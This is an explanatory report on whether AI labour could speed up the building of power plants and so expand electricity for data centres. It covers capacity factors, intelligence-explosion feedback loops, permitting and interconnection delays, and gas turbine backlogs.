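# Could advanced AI rapidly expand its own electricity supply?

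## What would it mean for AI to expand its own electricity supply?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as chatbots and coding agents run on specialised computer chips that need electricity. Companies keep these chips in data centres, which are buildings full of servers and the equipment to power and cool them. The companies developing the most capable AI now want to add chips faster than electricity suppliers in many places can connect them, so a shortage of power can slow the growth of AI even when a company has the money to expand.

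Some researchers think that AI could help remove this limit. If AI systems become able to do much of the work that people do, they could help design, approve and build power plants. The added electricity would run more chips, which would do more work, including work on further plants. Whether this cycle would start, and whether it would speed up, depends partly on AI and partly on physical inputs such as turbines, cables and concrete.

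### Power, energy and capacity factor

Power is the rate at which a plant produces electricity or a user consumes it. It is measured in gigawatts (GW), or billions of watts, and megawatts (MW), or millions of watts. Energy is the amount of electricity produced or consumed, and is measured here in terawatt-hours (TWh). One gigawatt sustained for a year (8,760 hours) amounts to 8.76 TWh.

A data centre that draws a steady 1 GW uses 8.76 TWh a year. A power plant with a maximum output of 1 GW produces less, because no plant runs at full output all year. A plant's capacity factor is its average output divided by its maximum output. The figures below are illustrative round numbers typical of American plants.

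| Plant with a maximum output of 1 GW | Capacity factor | Electricity in a year | Capacity that gives 1 GW on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear reactor | about 90% | 7.9 TWh | 1.1 GW |
| Gas plant (combined-cycle) | about 60% | 5.3 TWh | 1.7 GW |
| Solar farm | about 25% | 2.2 TWh | 4 GW |

The reasons behind the three percentages differ. A reactor stops mainly for refuelling and maintenance. Night, cloud and season limit a solar farm's output, and it needs batteries or other plants alongside it to supply power around the clock. A gas plant's figure depends largely on its operator, who turns it down when demand or prices fall and could run it for many more hours if a data centre wanted the output. Announcements of new capacity rarely adjust for these percentages, so "10 GW of solar" and "10 GW of nuclear" can sound alike even though the nuclear plants produce more than three times as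 much electricity.

### How much electricity data centres use

Data centres of all kinds used 485 TWh of electricity worldwide in 2025, an average draw of about 55 GW, according to the International Energy Agency's (IEA) *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That was about 1.7% of world consumption, which the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* puts at 28,600 TWh. Data-centre use rose 17% in 2025 and use by AI-focused data centres rose 50%, while total electricity demand grew 3%.

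The IEA projects that data centers will use about 950 TWh of electricity in 2030. Its later *World Energy Outlook 2026* projects 1,000 TWh, with AI facilities responsible for about three quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

The same outlook puts worldwide data-centre capacity at 120 GW, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (2026). That is more than twice the average draw in 2025, partly because capacity grew between the two dates. Operators also normally fill a new building with servers step by step, and they often ask for a larger grid connection than they need at first. A headline figure in gigawatts for a data centre is nearly always its capacity, and its actual consumption may be well below that.

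The computing equipment at the largest AI site can now draw about 1 GW, more than the city of San Diego's average of about 800 MW. The research group Epoch AI tracks construction through satellite images and permits. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the Anthropic-Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, first as of November 2026, at about 1,037 MW excluding cooling. SpaceX's Colossus 2, near Memphis, is second at about 946 MW. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

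### The cycle, link by link

Suppose AI systems help with power projects by checking designs, preparing grid studies, planning the work of crews or steering machines. Projects finish sooner, so more plants come into service each year. More electricity reaches data centres, and operators switch on chips that would otherwise have waited for a connection. Those chips run more copies of the AI systems, or more capable versions. Some of the added labour goes back into power projects, which completes a feedback loop.

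Each of these links can fail on its own. AI labour shortens a project only if it speeds up a step that is holding up others. Finishing a design a month early doesn't help if the site is still waiting for its transformer. A finished plant helps a data centre only if a line with spare capacity connects them. Asianet Newsable, citing the IEA's outlook, reports that planned data centres in Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than the peak demand that their grids can support.

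Extra electricity can expand AI only if there are also chips to use it. High-bandwidth memory, a component of every leading AI chip, has been in short supply since around late 2025, and the IEA expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. The agency also counts capital among the limits, since data-centre investment has outgrown what the technology companies can fund from their own balance sheets. When several inputs are scarce, increasing one of them produces growth only until another runs short. If a country doubled its power supply while memory production stayed flat, it would have cheaper electricity but hardly any more AI.

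Next, the chips have to do work that somebody wants. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an essay from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that AI without robots eventually runs out of valuable things to do. Once many digital experts are already checking every small decision, one more chip earns less than it costs. The essay gives no date or quantity for that point, but the argument applies directly to power plants, because much of the work of building them is moving earth, pouring foundations and pulling cable.

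The last link is that AI labour has to go back into energy. Its owners will sell it to whoever pays most, and utilities and plant builders must be able to use it. In an IEA survey of energy companies, the largest barrier to adopting AI was their own lack of digital skills. Scattered data and worries about privacy and cybersecurity also held them back. If this link fails, the AI industry can still grow, but only as an ordinary large customer of the power industry, and AI labour does not speed up the construction of power plants.

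### Software feedback and hardware feedback

A shortage of electricity would not stop every way in which AI could improve AI. In software feedback, AI systems improve AI algorithms while the hardware stays the same. 80,000 Hours gives the example of chips that run 10 million digital workers. Better algorithms have let a given number of chips run more than three times as many AI models each year, so if AI researchers compressed three years of such progress into one, the same chips would run about 270 million workers a year later, with no new power plants. These figures depend on AI that can do research at a human level, and on the past rate of improvement continuing through the compressed year.

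Hardware feedback is the cycle in which AI labour helps to produce more chips and more power, which run more AI labour. Electricity belongs to this one. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, divide the subject more finely. Their paper comes from Forethought, a research institute in Oxford, and by an intelligence explosion they mean a rapid rise in AI capabilities once AI systems can design and build better AI systems. They describe a software loop, which matches software feedback as defined above, and two loops that involve hardware:

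- In the chip technology loop, AI improves the quality of chips. The main example is the automation of all the mental research work at companies such as Nvidia, which designs chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which makes the machines that print them.
- In the chip production loop, AI and robots increase the quantity of chips. They mine and transport the raw materials, build the chip factories and operate them.

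Electricity has no separate loop in this scheme and comes in mostly through chip production. The authors list energy production, along with mining and construction, as part of the industrial base that an explosion would involve if it needed all three loops. Energy also limits how far growth can go. The authors estimate that the chip production loop could raise effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, by about five orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and that a civilisation capturing all of the sun's energy from space could gain nine more.

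Better chips do more computing with each watt of electricity. The largest data centers give an idea of the effect. New Carlisle leads in electrical power, but Colossus 2 leads in computing power. Kiplinger's *Mapping the Mega Data Centers Powering the AI Revolution* lists Colossus 2 at the equivalent of 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips and New Carlisle at 818,000. If the power and computing rankings describe the same stage of construction, Colossus 2 gets nearly 50% more computing from each megawatt.

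Efficiency gains won't necessarily end the power shortage. The electricity used for a given AI task has recently fallen by a factor of ten or more each year, according to the IEA, but total use by AI-focused data centres still rose by half in 2025. People adopted AI faster and moved to video, reasoning and agent tasks, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query.

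Davidson and colleagues concede that their choice of three loops is somewhat arbitrary and that they could be subdivided. Power is a good candidate for separate treatment because the factories, permits and trades needed for a gas plant or solar farm have little in common with those needed for a chip factory, and a country could succeed at only one of the two.

### Buying power, speeding up its construction, and building it

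AI "expanding its own electricity supply" could mean any of three things. The most modest is that AI companies buy more of the supply that exists or that others are already able to build. They sign power purchase agreements (long-term contracts for a plant's output), queue for grid connections, and install gas generators beside their data centres. The IEA thinks 15 to 27 GW of onsite gas plant may be powering data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States, though only about a fifth of the US projects had begun clearing land or building when it checked by satellite. To supply power reliably, onsite generators need 30% to 70% more capacity than the demand they serve.

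These purchases are large and can lead to new plants, but AI does none of the work in them. An aluminium producer with the same budget could sign the same contracts. Where equipment is scarce, money may only change who gets it. Gas turbine orders rose 70% in 2025, and while manufacturers cannot keep up, selling a turbine to a data centre makes some utility wait longer for one. Contracts can also make the physical supply look cleaner than it is. Tom's Hardware reports that renewable plants account for nearly half of data centres' purchase agreements, but coal and gas provide closer to 60% of the electricity.

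A stronger claim is that AI speeds up construction by human crews. The strongest is that AI and robots do the building. Only these two would amount to AI expanding its own supply, because in both, more AI labour speeds up construction other than through AI companies' spending.

It helps to separate three cases, because the evidence for each is so different. In the planning case, AI does mental work and people build. AI can help with design, paperwork, purchasing and scheduling, but it does not increase the number of electricians or cranes. In the robot case, AI also controls machines that do physical work. The extreme version is full automation, where AI and robots can do every mental and physical task that production needs. Models of an "industrial explosion", in which machines build more machines without human labour, assume full automation from the start. In the technology case, AI has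 also developed better energy technology, such as solar panels that need less material or reactors that factories can turn out quickly. This could happen while people still do the building.

Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate software work first, then chip research, then chip production, partly because robotics has progressed more slowly than other areas of AI. By the same reasoning, AI would help plan energy projects well before the energy sector was fully automated. A growth rate from a model in which robots do everything therefore can't be used to estimate how much a capable AI planner could help a gas project that starts next year.

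### When does the cycle accelerate?

A cycle in which AI expands its own power supply can work without speeding up. Suppose a country's power supply doubles every four years, and AI then cuts the doubling time to two years and keeps it there. The supply would grow exponentially, and much faster than before, but each doubling would still take two years. The cycle speeds up only if each doubling of power makes the next one quicker.

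Davidson and colleagues explain that a loop speeds up if doubling all its inputs more than doubles its output, because the next doubling then has more than twice the resources and takes less time. If output less than doubles, progress slows down. For growth in the electricity supply to speed up, doubling the power must more than double the ability to add power, through its effects on chips, AI labour and construction.

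The IEA expects growth in electricity consumption by AI-focused data centres to slow. Their consumption grew 50% in 2025, a rate that would double it in about 1.7 years. The IEA expects it to triple between 2025 and 2030, which is about 25% a year and would double it in a little over three years. It attributes the slowdown to bottlenecks in equipment and chips. The projection does not account for AI that builds power plants, so it is not evidence that such AI couldn't rapidly expand its electricity supply, but the AI would have to reverse this slowdown.

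A shorter doubling time for electricity supply would count as evidence of the cycle only if the speed-up came from the added AI labour and continued after spending had levelled off. A rush of investment can also shorten the doubling time for a while. The record for the largest AI site, for example, has doubled every seven months with human crews and very large budgets.

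## How long does a new power plant take, and which step sets the pace?

A power plant developer has to secure a site, obtain permits, arrange a grid connection, order equipment, and build and test the plant. Some of these steps can overlap, so the total time depends on whichever chain of dependent steps takes the longest, which project managers call the critical path.

The table gives rough times from the start of main construction to commercial operation, assuming equipment arrives when crews need it. In the United States, the wait before construction is often longer than construction itself.

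| Plant | Construction in the US | Construction in China | What most often sets the pace in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined-cycle gas | 2 to 3 years | about 2 years | Turbine delivery |
| Solar farm with batteries | 1 to 2 years | 1 year or less | Grid connection |
| Nuclear reactor | about 10 years at the latest plant | 5 to 7 years | Construction |

*The Rise of AI*, from the National Center for Energy Analytics, an American think tank that favours natural gas, gives whole-project times of two to five years for gas turbines and engines, and five to ten years for new reactors and for new transmission lines to distant solar and wind farms. The two-year figure for gas fits a buyer who already has a turbine on order or settles for small machines. The figure for solar includes building the long line, so a solar farm beside its customer, or beside a line with spare capacity, can be much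 quicker.

### A combined-cycle gas plant

In a combined-cycle plant, a gas turbine similar to a jet engine drives a generator, and its hot exhaust boils water to drive a steam turbine. The steam turbine generates about half as much electricity as the gas turbine, without extra fuel. The developer needs a site close to a large gas pipeline, a transmission line and usually a source of cooling water. Buying the land may take only months, but a new branch of the pipeline can take years.

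The main permit concerns air pollution. The developer measures the existing air quality, models how the plant's emissions will spread, and shows that its pollution controls are among the best available. State officials check the calculations, publish a draft permit, answer comments from the public and set limits on emissions. For a large plant, federal law gives them a year to decide after the application is complete. Completing an application can take many months, and opponents can appeal the permit after it is issued.

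The developer can order the turbine before the permits arrive, at the risk of losing a deposit. That risk has become hard to avoid because the wait for a turbine is so long. According to IWR Online's *Gas-Fired Power Plants* (2026), manufacturers had a backlog of about 110 GW at the end of 2025 and could make only 60 to 70 GW a year, largely because few suppliers can cast the most demanding turbine blades. That backlog is less than two years of work, but a new buyer can wait much longer because other customers have reserved production slots without yet placing firm orders, and a plant designed around one model can't easily switch to another. Casey Handmer, who runs the synthetic-fuel company Terraform Industries, said in *China is killing the US on energy*, a 2025 podcast interview, that buyers had already claimed nearly all production before about 2030.

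Construction then takes two to three years. Crews pour foundations, set the turbines on them, erect the boiler that captures the exhaust heat and weld the high-pressure pipework. Commissioning takes the last few months. Engineers blow steam through the pipes to clear debris, fire the turbine for the first time, synchronise the generator with the grid and run the plant at full output to check that it performs as the manufacturer promised. To get power sooner, a developer can start up the gas turbine alone, which supplies about two thirds of the final output, and add the steam section later.

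A delivered turbine is not always ready to run. IWR Online reports that manufacturers have shipped some large turbines without complete rotors or blades to keep projects on schedule, and crews finish the assembly on site. GE Vernova and its rivals are expanding, but the market observers IWR Online cites expect total capacity to rise by only 20% to 25%.

### A solar farm with batteries

A solar farm needs roughly 5 to 10 acres per megawatt, far more than a gas plant, but it does not need a pipeline or much water. The developer leases the land from farmers or ranchers, surveys it for protected species, archaeological remains and flood risk, and asks the county for permission to build. Some counties have banned large solar farms or require wide gaps between panels and houses. A project on federal land also needs a federal environmental review.

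To build a solar farm, crews drive steel posts into the ground, fit frames that tilt to follow the sun, bolt on the panels and lay cable to the inverters. The inverters convert direct current into the alternating current that the grid uses. Batteries come in containers that need little more than a foundation and a connection. Crews repeat the same few tasks over thousands of rows, so a developer can finish sooner by hiring more crews. The farm can also start producing power in blocks, while a nuclear reactor produces none until it is nearly complete.

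In May 2025 alone, China connected about 93 GW of new solar capacity, more than the United States usually adds in a year, as developers hurried to finish before less generous pricing rules took effect in June. Many projects had started months earlier, so the figure does not measure how long each one took, but it does show that panels and building crews need not limit the pace of solar construction. For an American solar farm that is ready to build, the usual obstacle is the grid connection.

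### What an interconnection study does

An interconnection study is a set of computer simulations. Engineers take a model of the network as they expect it to look in several years, add the proposed plant at full output and calculate the power flow on every line. They then remove lines and transformers one by one to see whether losing any of them would overload another. Further simulations calculate how much current would flow in a short circuit and test whether generators would stay synchronized after a fault. If the network fails a test, the engineers specify an upgrade, such as a heavier cable or a new substation, and estimate its cost, most of which the developer usually pays.

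The simulations take far less time than the process around them, because each result depends on which other plants go ahead. If one developer withdraws, an upgrade the others were going to share may become unnecessary or cost each of them more, and the engineers may have to start again. In 2023 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates transmission between states, ordered most grid operators to study projects in groups and demand larger deposits, so that speculative projects would leave early.

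Some developers now give up on projects sooner, according to *Queues Are Healing* (2026) by Interconnection.fyi, a company that sells data on grid-connection queues. Those who withdrew in the first half of 2026 had typically waited 21 months, against 35 months in 2025. In the Southwest Power Pool, a grid operator in the central states, developers withdrew 126 projects totaling 28.5 GW when one group of applicants saw its first results in 2026. Projects that reached operation had waited a median of 4.8 years, down from 5.5. Developers applied for most of those projects around 2021, before the reforms, so the drop may be a poor guide to how long developers who apply now will wait.

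The Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory collects data from grid-connection queues that cover about 98% of American generating capacity. Its July 2026 edition, as summarised by the American Public Power Association, gives a median of well over three years from connection request to signed agreement in 2025, and more than five years from request to operation in the regions with data. Of the capacity that developers proposed between 2000 and 2020, only 13% was running by the end of 2025, and developers had withdrawn 75%. Even after signing an agreement, more than 40% dropped out. The 2,061 GW in the queue at the end of 2025 is therefore a poor guide to how much developers will build.

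These waiting times also overstate the delay that the grid causes. During the same five years, the developer negotiates leases, seeks permits, finds a buyer for the electricity and builds the plant. Eliminating the study would save only the time when no other work is under way.

When a study finds that a region needs a new long-distance line, the wait grows again. Transmission lines take seven to ten years on average, mostly because of permits, according to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. One line can cross hundreds of properties and several states, and any one of those landowners or states can delay the whole project. The National Center for Energy Analytics sees no clear way to build such lines much faster and considers gas pipelines far quicker to build.

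### A nuclear reactor

Before a company can build a reactor in the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must find the design and site safe. Its staff check how the reactor would behave if a pipe broke or the pumps lost power. They also assess earthquake and flood risks, examine emergency plans, and write an environmental review. Members of the public can contest the application before a panel of judges. The Commission has also had to hold a hearing on a new plant even when nobody contested it.

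Construction took longer than licensing for units 3 and 4 at Vogtle in Georgia, the newest reactors that an American company has built from scratch. The operator applied for a licence in March 2008 and received it in February 2012. Unit 3 began commercial operation in July 2023, more than 15 years after the application. Licensing took just under 4 of those years and construction took most of the rest, during which the main contractor went bankrupt. The R Street Institute describes reactor permitting as taking a decade. That is fair if it includes the separate approval of the reactor design, which for Vogtle began in 2002.

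Fuqing 5, China's first Hualong One reactor, took five years and eight months from first concrete in May 2015 to commercial operation in January 2021. That excludes site preparation and government approval, so it is comparable to Vogtle's ten years of construction, not the full 15. China has kept building reactors for decades, so its crews and suppliers move from one project to the next. Vogtle's builders had to train much of their workforce and revive a supply chain after a gap of about thirty years.

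### How Washington has shortened its reviews

A May 2025 executive order gave the NRC 18 months to overhaul its rules and set an 18-month limit for certain licensing decisions. In March 2026 the NRC finished Part 53, a new licensing route for reactors of any type. The older rules assumed reactors cooled by ordinary water, so companies with other designs had to seek exemptions. NRC officials said those companies will no longer need them. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Exchange Monitor (2026) that decisions might take less than 18 months.

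NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026) loosened the procedure for mandatory hearings from May. In October the agency made it easier for companies to reuse safety findings from demonstration reactors authorised by the Department of Energy or the Department of War. A rule published on 3 November sets deadlines for contested hearings. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports that these are usually 18 months for the most complex applications, such as a new commercial reactor without an approved design, and 12 months for simpler ones. Some increases in the output of existing reactors qualify for the fastest track, which is six months according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026). The deadlines apply to hearings that the NRC announces from 3 December.

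Judges used to wait for the staff to finish their technical review, so a contested hearing added its full length to the process. Under the hearing rule, the two will overlap. The NRC's general counsel, Matt Pociask, said the hearing "will never be the long pole in the tent", The Vanguard USA reports. If he is right, the staff's review would set the pace of licensing, and shortening hearings further would not speed it up.

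The broadest part of the overhaul was still a proposal when Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* appeared in September 2026. Even a fully successful overhaul, with an 18-month review, would have saved Vogtle only about two and a half of its fifteen years.

Environmental reviews have changed too. The National Environmental Policy Act requires a federal agency to study a major project's likely environmental effects before approving or funding it. Staff describe the site, compare alternatives, predict the effects on wildlife, water and neighbours, publish a draft and respond to comments. The act does not forbid harmful projects, but a court can stop one if the study was inadequate, so agencies have written very long documents to guard against lawsuits.

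In 2023 Congress gave agencies two years to finish a full environmental study and one year for a shorter assessment. Since July 2025, developers can halve those deadlines by paying 125% of the review's expected cost. In May 2025 the Supreme Court, in a case about a Utah railway, told judges to defer more to agencies on how much to study. The White House also withdrew the government-wide regulations that had governed these reviews since the 1970s. These changes matter more for pipelines, long transmission lines and projects on federal land than for gas plants on private land, many of which never needed a full federal study. Solar and wind projects faced a new delay in July 2025, when the Interior Department began requiring its top officials to sign off on many steps in their approvals.

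### Rules for connecting data centres

A data centre needs its own approval, whoever supplies the electricity. The grid operator or local utility checks whether the network can deliver the power at peak times, and what would happen if the data centre suddenly disconnected. These rules have been changing throughout 2026.

In June, FERC gave all six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction 60 days to defend their rules for large users or rewrite them. It asked for faster studies, protection for other customers from the cost of new lines, clearer terms for data centres beside power plants, and new services for users that can reduce their demand. The orders cover new customers with a peak demand of 50 MW or more at a single site, connected at above 69 kilovolts, according to National Law Review's *FERC Show Cause Orders on Large Load Interconnection* (2026).

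Services for flexible users could save the most time. A grid that is full on the hottest afternoon of the year has room to spare in most other hours, so a data centre that agrees to draw less during the tight hours may be able to connect before the utility has built an upgrade. FERC has already required PJM, the grid operator for 13 states between New Jersey and Illinois, to offer such arrangements to customers located beside a power plant (National Law Review, *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load*, 2026). The data centre then bears the risk of shortfalls that the utility would otherwise have prevented by building more lines, and it needs its own generators or batteries to cover them.

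Reform can also fail. PJM proposed curtailing large users that did not bring matching new generation, but FERC rejected most of the plan on 9 October. Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*, reports that the commission found the curtailment plan intruded on states' powers and might be discriminatory.

Texas had a reputation for quick connections, and its grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), is largely outside FERC's control. On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott stopped ERCOT from approving more data centres until it had audited all those in its queue. Requests for new power had reached 474 GW, about 90% of it for data centres, according to Foley & Lardner's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). That is more than four times the Texas grid's record demand. ERCOT suspended Batch Zero, a planned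 group assessment whose first notices were due on 7 August, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026).

In September Abbott extended the halt to environmental permits, according to National Law Review's *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting* (2026). This also affected companies that planned to avoid the grid, because gas generators on a data centre's own site need an air permit. When campaigners noticed that some permits were still going through, the state's environmental regulator shut down its automated filing system and required paper applications, Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports. An AI system that could write a flawless application in an hour would not have got a permit any sooner that month.

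The regulator resumed its reviews in November. One of the first permits went to SpaceX, for a $24 billion data centre, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. The restart covered environmental permits but not grid approvals. ERCOT plans to report its full findings on 10 December, and the state's utility commission is due to discuss them a week later. Texas will change governors soon afterwards, because Abbott lost the 3 November election to Gina Hinojosa, who has promised her own moratorium until legislators pass stricter laws.

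### Ways round the grid

A data centre can generate its own electricity. xAI did this in Memphis. Handmer told Patel that the company bought an existing building, tapped a local gas line and brought in turbines on trucks. A gas pipeline can usually carry far more energy than an overhead power line and is easier to upgrade. Data centres can also use gas-fired piston engines or fuel cells, which produce electricity from gas through a chemical reaction without burning it. According to IWR Online, the manufacturer Bloom Energy says it delivered fuel cells for an Oracle data centre in about 55 days instead of the planned 90. The 55 days cover only delivery, and the site still needed gas and permits.

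Small turbines that release their exhaust heat into the air are faster to build than a combined-cycle plant, but they burn roughly 40% more gas per unit of electricity. If gas costs $4 per million British thermal units, fuel for a steady 1 GW costs about $330 million a year with small turbines and about $230 million with a combined-cycle plant.

A data centre that draws 1 GW needs 1.3 to 1.7 GW of on-site generators under the IEA's margin for spare capacity, because no neighbouring plant takes over when a generator breaks down. IWR Online reports that turbine equipment could cost $600 per kilowatt by the end of 2027. At that price, the turbines alone would cost between $780 million and about $1 billion. The rest of the plant costs considerably more.

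AI companies can afford the extra fuel that inefficient gas generators burn. The National Center for Energy Analytics puts the cost of a 1 GW data centre at about $10 billion, plus $20 billion for the chips. If the chips lose their value over five years, leaving them idle for a year wastes about $4 billion, forty times the extra fuel bill. Handmer adds that electricity is only about 10% of what an AI company spends on answering customers' requests, so it could pay several times the normal price for power. This explains why companies choose gas generators that a utility would think wasteful. But paying more does not create more turbines, and Handmer expects that gas will eventually stop being cheap as exports grow.

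Off-grid solar avoids both the turbine queue and the interconnection queue. The 4 GW of panels needed to supply a steady 1 GW would occupy roughly 20,000 to 40,000 acres. The data centre would also need about 16 gigawatt-hours of batteries to cover about 16 hours of darkness and weak sun. At illustrative prices of $1 per watt for the solar farm and $200 per kilowatt-hour for the batteries, the solar farm would cost $4 billion and the batteries $3.2 billion. Together that is about a quarter of the National Center for Energy Analytics' figure for the data centre and its chips.

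The reliability of a solar and battery system depends on the worst weeks of the year. Winter days can give half the sunlight of summer days, and a week of cloud would drain any affordable battery. The owner can add many more panels and batteries that stand idle for most of the year, or keep gas generators that run only in the bad weeks. The generators are cheaper, but they bring back some of the demand for turbines and engines. The data centre could also do less work on dark days, which is easier when it is training models than when it is serving customers.

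A data centre in orbit could avoid night and clouds almost entirely and would need neither land nor a grid, but its mass is the obstacle. Even at a light 20 kg per kilowatt for panels, radiators and servers together, a 1 GW data centre would weigh 20,000 tonnes, several times the total mass that the world's rockets carried into orbit in 2025.

### Electricians and construction crews

These projects all draw on the same trades. The United States has roughly 800,000 electricians, who also wire homes, factories and the data centres themselves. An apprenticeship takes four or five years, longer than building a gas plant, so training new electricians cannot relieve a shortage in time for the project that causes it. Pipe welders and heavy-crane operators also take years to train. Higher wages attract workers from other projects or regions, which may leave a hospital or a substation unfinished.

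The need for labour varies greatly between technologies. At the peak of construction, the Vogtle nuclear plant employed more than 9,000 workers, while a large gas plant needs hundreds to about a thousand. A solar farm needs several hundred, many of whom can learn the work in weeks. Figures per gigawatt understate how hard it is to staff long power lines, because crews have to work around existing wires and roads. Handmer thinks this partly explains why delivering electricity has become more expensive than generating it.

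Factories can take over some of the construction work. Battery containers arrive already wired, and gas plant builders order pipework in large finished sections. Some reactor companies plan to build most of a reactor in a factory. These methods require fewer workers on site, but they make construction depend on factory capacity.

AI limited to planning could improve crews' schedules and reduce rework. Robots that weld or pull cable could ease the labor shortage directly, but only if there were enough of them and they could handle mud, weather and changes to the drawings.

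### A worked example

Suppose a developer decides today to build a gas plant. Permits will take 3 years, the turbine order 4, and construction 2.5. The first two can start now, but construction can't begin until both are done. The turbine order takes longer than the permits, so the plant will take 4 + 2.5 = 6.5 years.

| Change | Wait before construction | Construction | Total | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
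| None | 4 years (turbine) | 2.5 years | 6.5 years | – |
| Abolish permits | 4 years (turbine) | 2.5 years | 6.5 years | 0 |
| Halve the turbine wait | 3 years (permits) | 2.5 years | 5.5 years | 1 year |
| Do both | 2 years (turbine) | 2.5 years | 4.5 years | 2 years |
| Halve construction only | 4 years (turbine) | 1.25 years | 5.25 years | 1.25 years |

Abolishing permits alone saves no time, because the developer still has to wait for the turbine. Halving the turbine wait cuts it by two years but shortens the project by only one, because the permits then take longer than the turbine. Making both changes saves two years, more than the separate savings combined. To estimate how much sooner a plant would open if AI sped up one step, we therefore also need to know how long the other steps would take at that time.

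Construction comes after the waits for permits and the turbine, so every month that crews save on it shortens the project, however long those take. This favours construction robots over planning software. A good planner can still help by changing the order of work. If the first year of construction consists of foundations and buildings that do not need the turbine, crews can start when the permits arrive in year 3. The turbine arrives in year 4, the remaining 1.5 years of work follow, and the plant opens after 5.5 years instead of 6.5. Experienced developers already do this where their lenders accept the risk.

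The grid connection adds a third wait. Suppose it takes 5 years to get from application to a live line, close to the recent American median. In the original plan, the line is ready 1.5 years before the plant. If the developer avoids permits and halves the turbine wait, the plant is finished after 4.5 years and stands idle for six months, unless its customer is next door and can run without the grid.

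## How fast can the factories that make turbines, transformers and solar panels grow?

The wait for a turbine, transformer, reactor vessel or solar panel depends on how many the factories finish each year and how many earlier orders they have to fill. Turbine makers have years of unfilled orders and plan to grow slowly, while solar panel makers can produce nearly twice what their customers install.

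### How manufacturers make a gas turbine

A gas turbine compresses air, burns gas in it and uses the hot exhaust to push rows of blades that turn a shaft. In the largest machines the exhaust reaches about 1,600°C, above the melting point of the nickel alloy in the blades. The blades survive because cooler air flows through narrow channels inside them and a thin ceramic coating protects the outside.

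To cast a turbine blade, a foundry moulds a wax copy around a ceramic core shaped like the blade's cooling channels. Workers dip the copy in ceramic slurry many times, letting each layer dry, then melt out the wax and pour in molten alloy under vacuum. For the most demanding blades, the furnace cools the metal slowly from one end so that it solidifies as a single crystal, because hot metal tends to crack where crystals meet. Chemicals then dissolve the core, and technicians X-ray the blade, drill cooling holes and apply the coating. A flaw at any stage can turn the blade into scrap.

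The blades slot into heavy metal discs. A forge squeezes each disc into shape in a press that exerts thousands of tonnes of force, then heat-treats it. Few companies own a large enough press. The turbine maker machines the discs and casings, assembles the rotor and spins it above its working speed to check that it is sound and balanced. A new design also needs months on a test stand, then years in service before banks and insurers treat it as proven.

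Those years of proof help explain why three companies make most of the world's large gas turbines: GE Vernova of the United States, Siemens Energy of Germany and Mitsubishi Power of Japan. High prices are attracting others. Patel (2026), in *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*, reports that the Italian manufacturer Ansaldo Energia is returning to the U.S. market while the big three expand. A fourth supplier needs the same kinds of castings and forgings, so it adds less to total output than it seems to.

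Hot-section blades are the scarcest gas turbine parts. The Vanguard USA's *Oak Ridge report puts gas turbine waits past five years* (2026) describes a workshop that Oak Ridge National Laboratory hosted in spring 2026. Manufacturers and researchers there also worried about the supply of metals for alloys and coatings, including cobalt, hafnium, rhenium and yttrium, and about a lack of workers in precision casting. Many turbines from the boom around 2000 now need major overhauls, so their owners are competing with buyers of new turbines for the same suppliers.

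### Firm orders and reserved slots

Headlines about backlogs often add firm orders and slot reservations together. A firm order commits the customer to buying a particular machine, while a reservation is a payment to hold a place in the production schedule and decide later. The table shows GE Vernova's totals in gigawatts.

| Date | Firm orders | Reserved slots | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 29 | 33 | 62 |
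| December 2025 | – | – | 83 |
| March 2026 | – | – | 100 |
| June 2026 | 53 | 63 | 116 |
| December 2026 (company forecast) | – | – | at least 130 |

The first split comes from Utility Dive's *GE Vernova bullish on electrical infrastructure as turbine backlog grows* (2025) and the second from Turbomachinery Magazine's *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW* (2026). dpa-AFX's *GE Vernova wächst weiter rasant* (2026) reports that GE Vernova raised its year-end forecast from 125 GW to 130 GW in late October. The company signed contracts for 52 GW between January and September, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026). Even at its target rate of 20 GW a year, it could have built only 15 GW in those nine months.

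The firm orders from June would keep GE Vernova's factories busy for a little over two and a half years at 20 GW a year. Building the full 116 GW would take until early 2031 if output rises as the company plans. This is consistent with *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026), which reports that in July the company was taking reservations for 2031. If a third of the customers with reservations gave up their slots, the queue would shorten by about nine months.

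Siemens Energy had a gas turbine backlog of nearly 70 GW in August after booking 15 GW in a single quarter, and quoted waits of three years or more (Penrod, 2026, *Siemens' gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*). Mitsubishi had about 35 GW. The three totals add up to roughly 220 GW, more than three years of output for the whole industry, though the companies may not count reservations in the same way. Siemens Energy's gas division took €32.8 billion of orders in the year to September, 46% more than the year before (*Bir yılda 4,1 milyar Euro net kâr! Siemens Energy rekor kırdı*, 2026).

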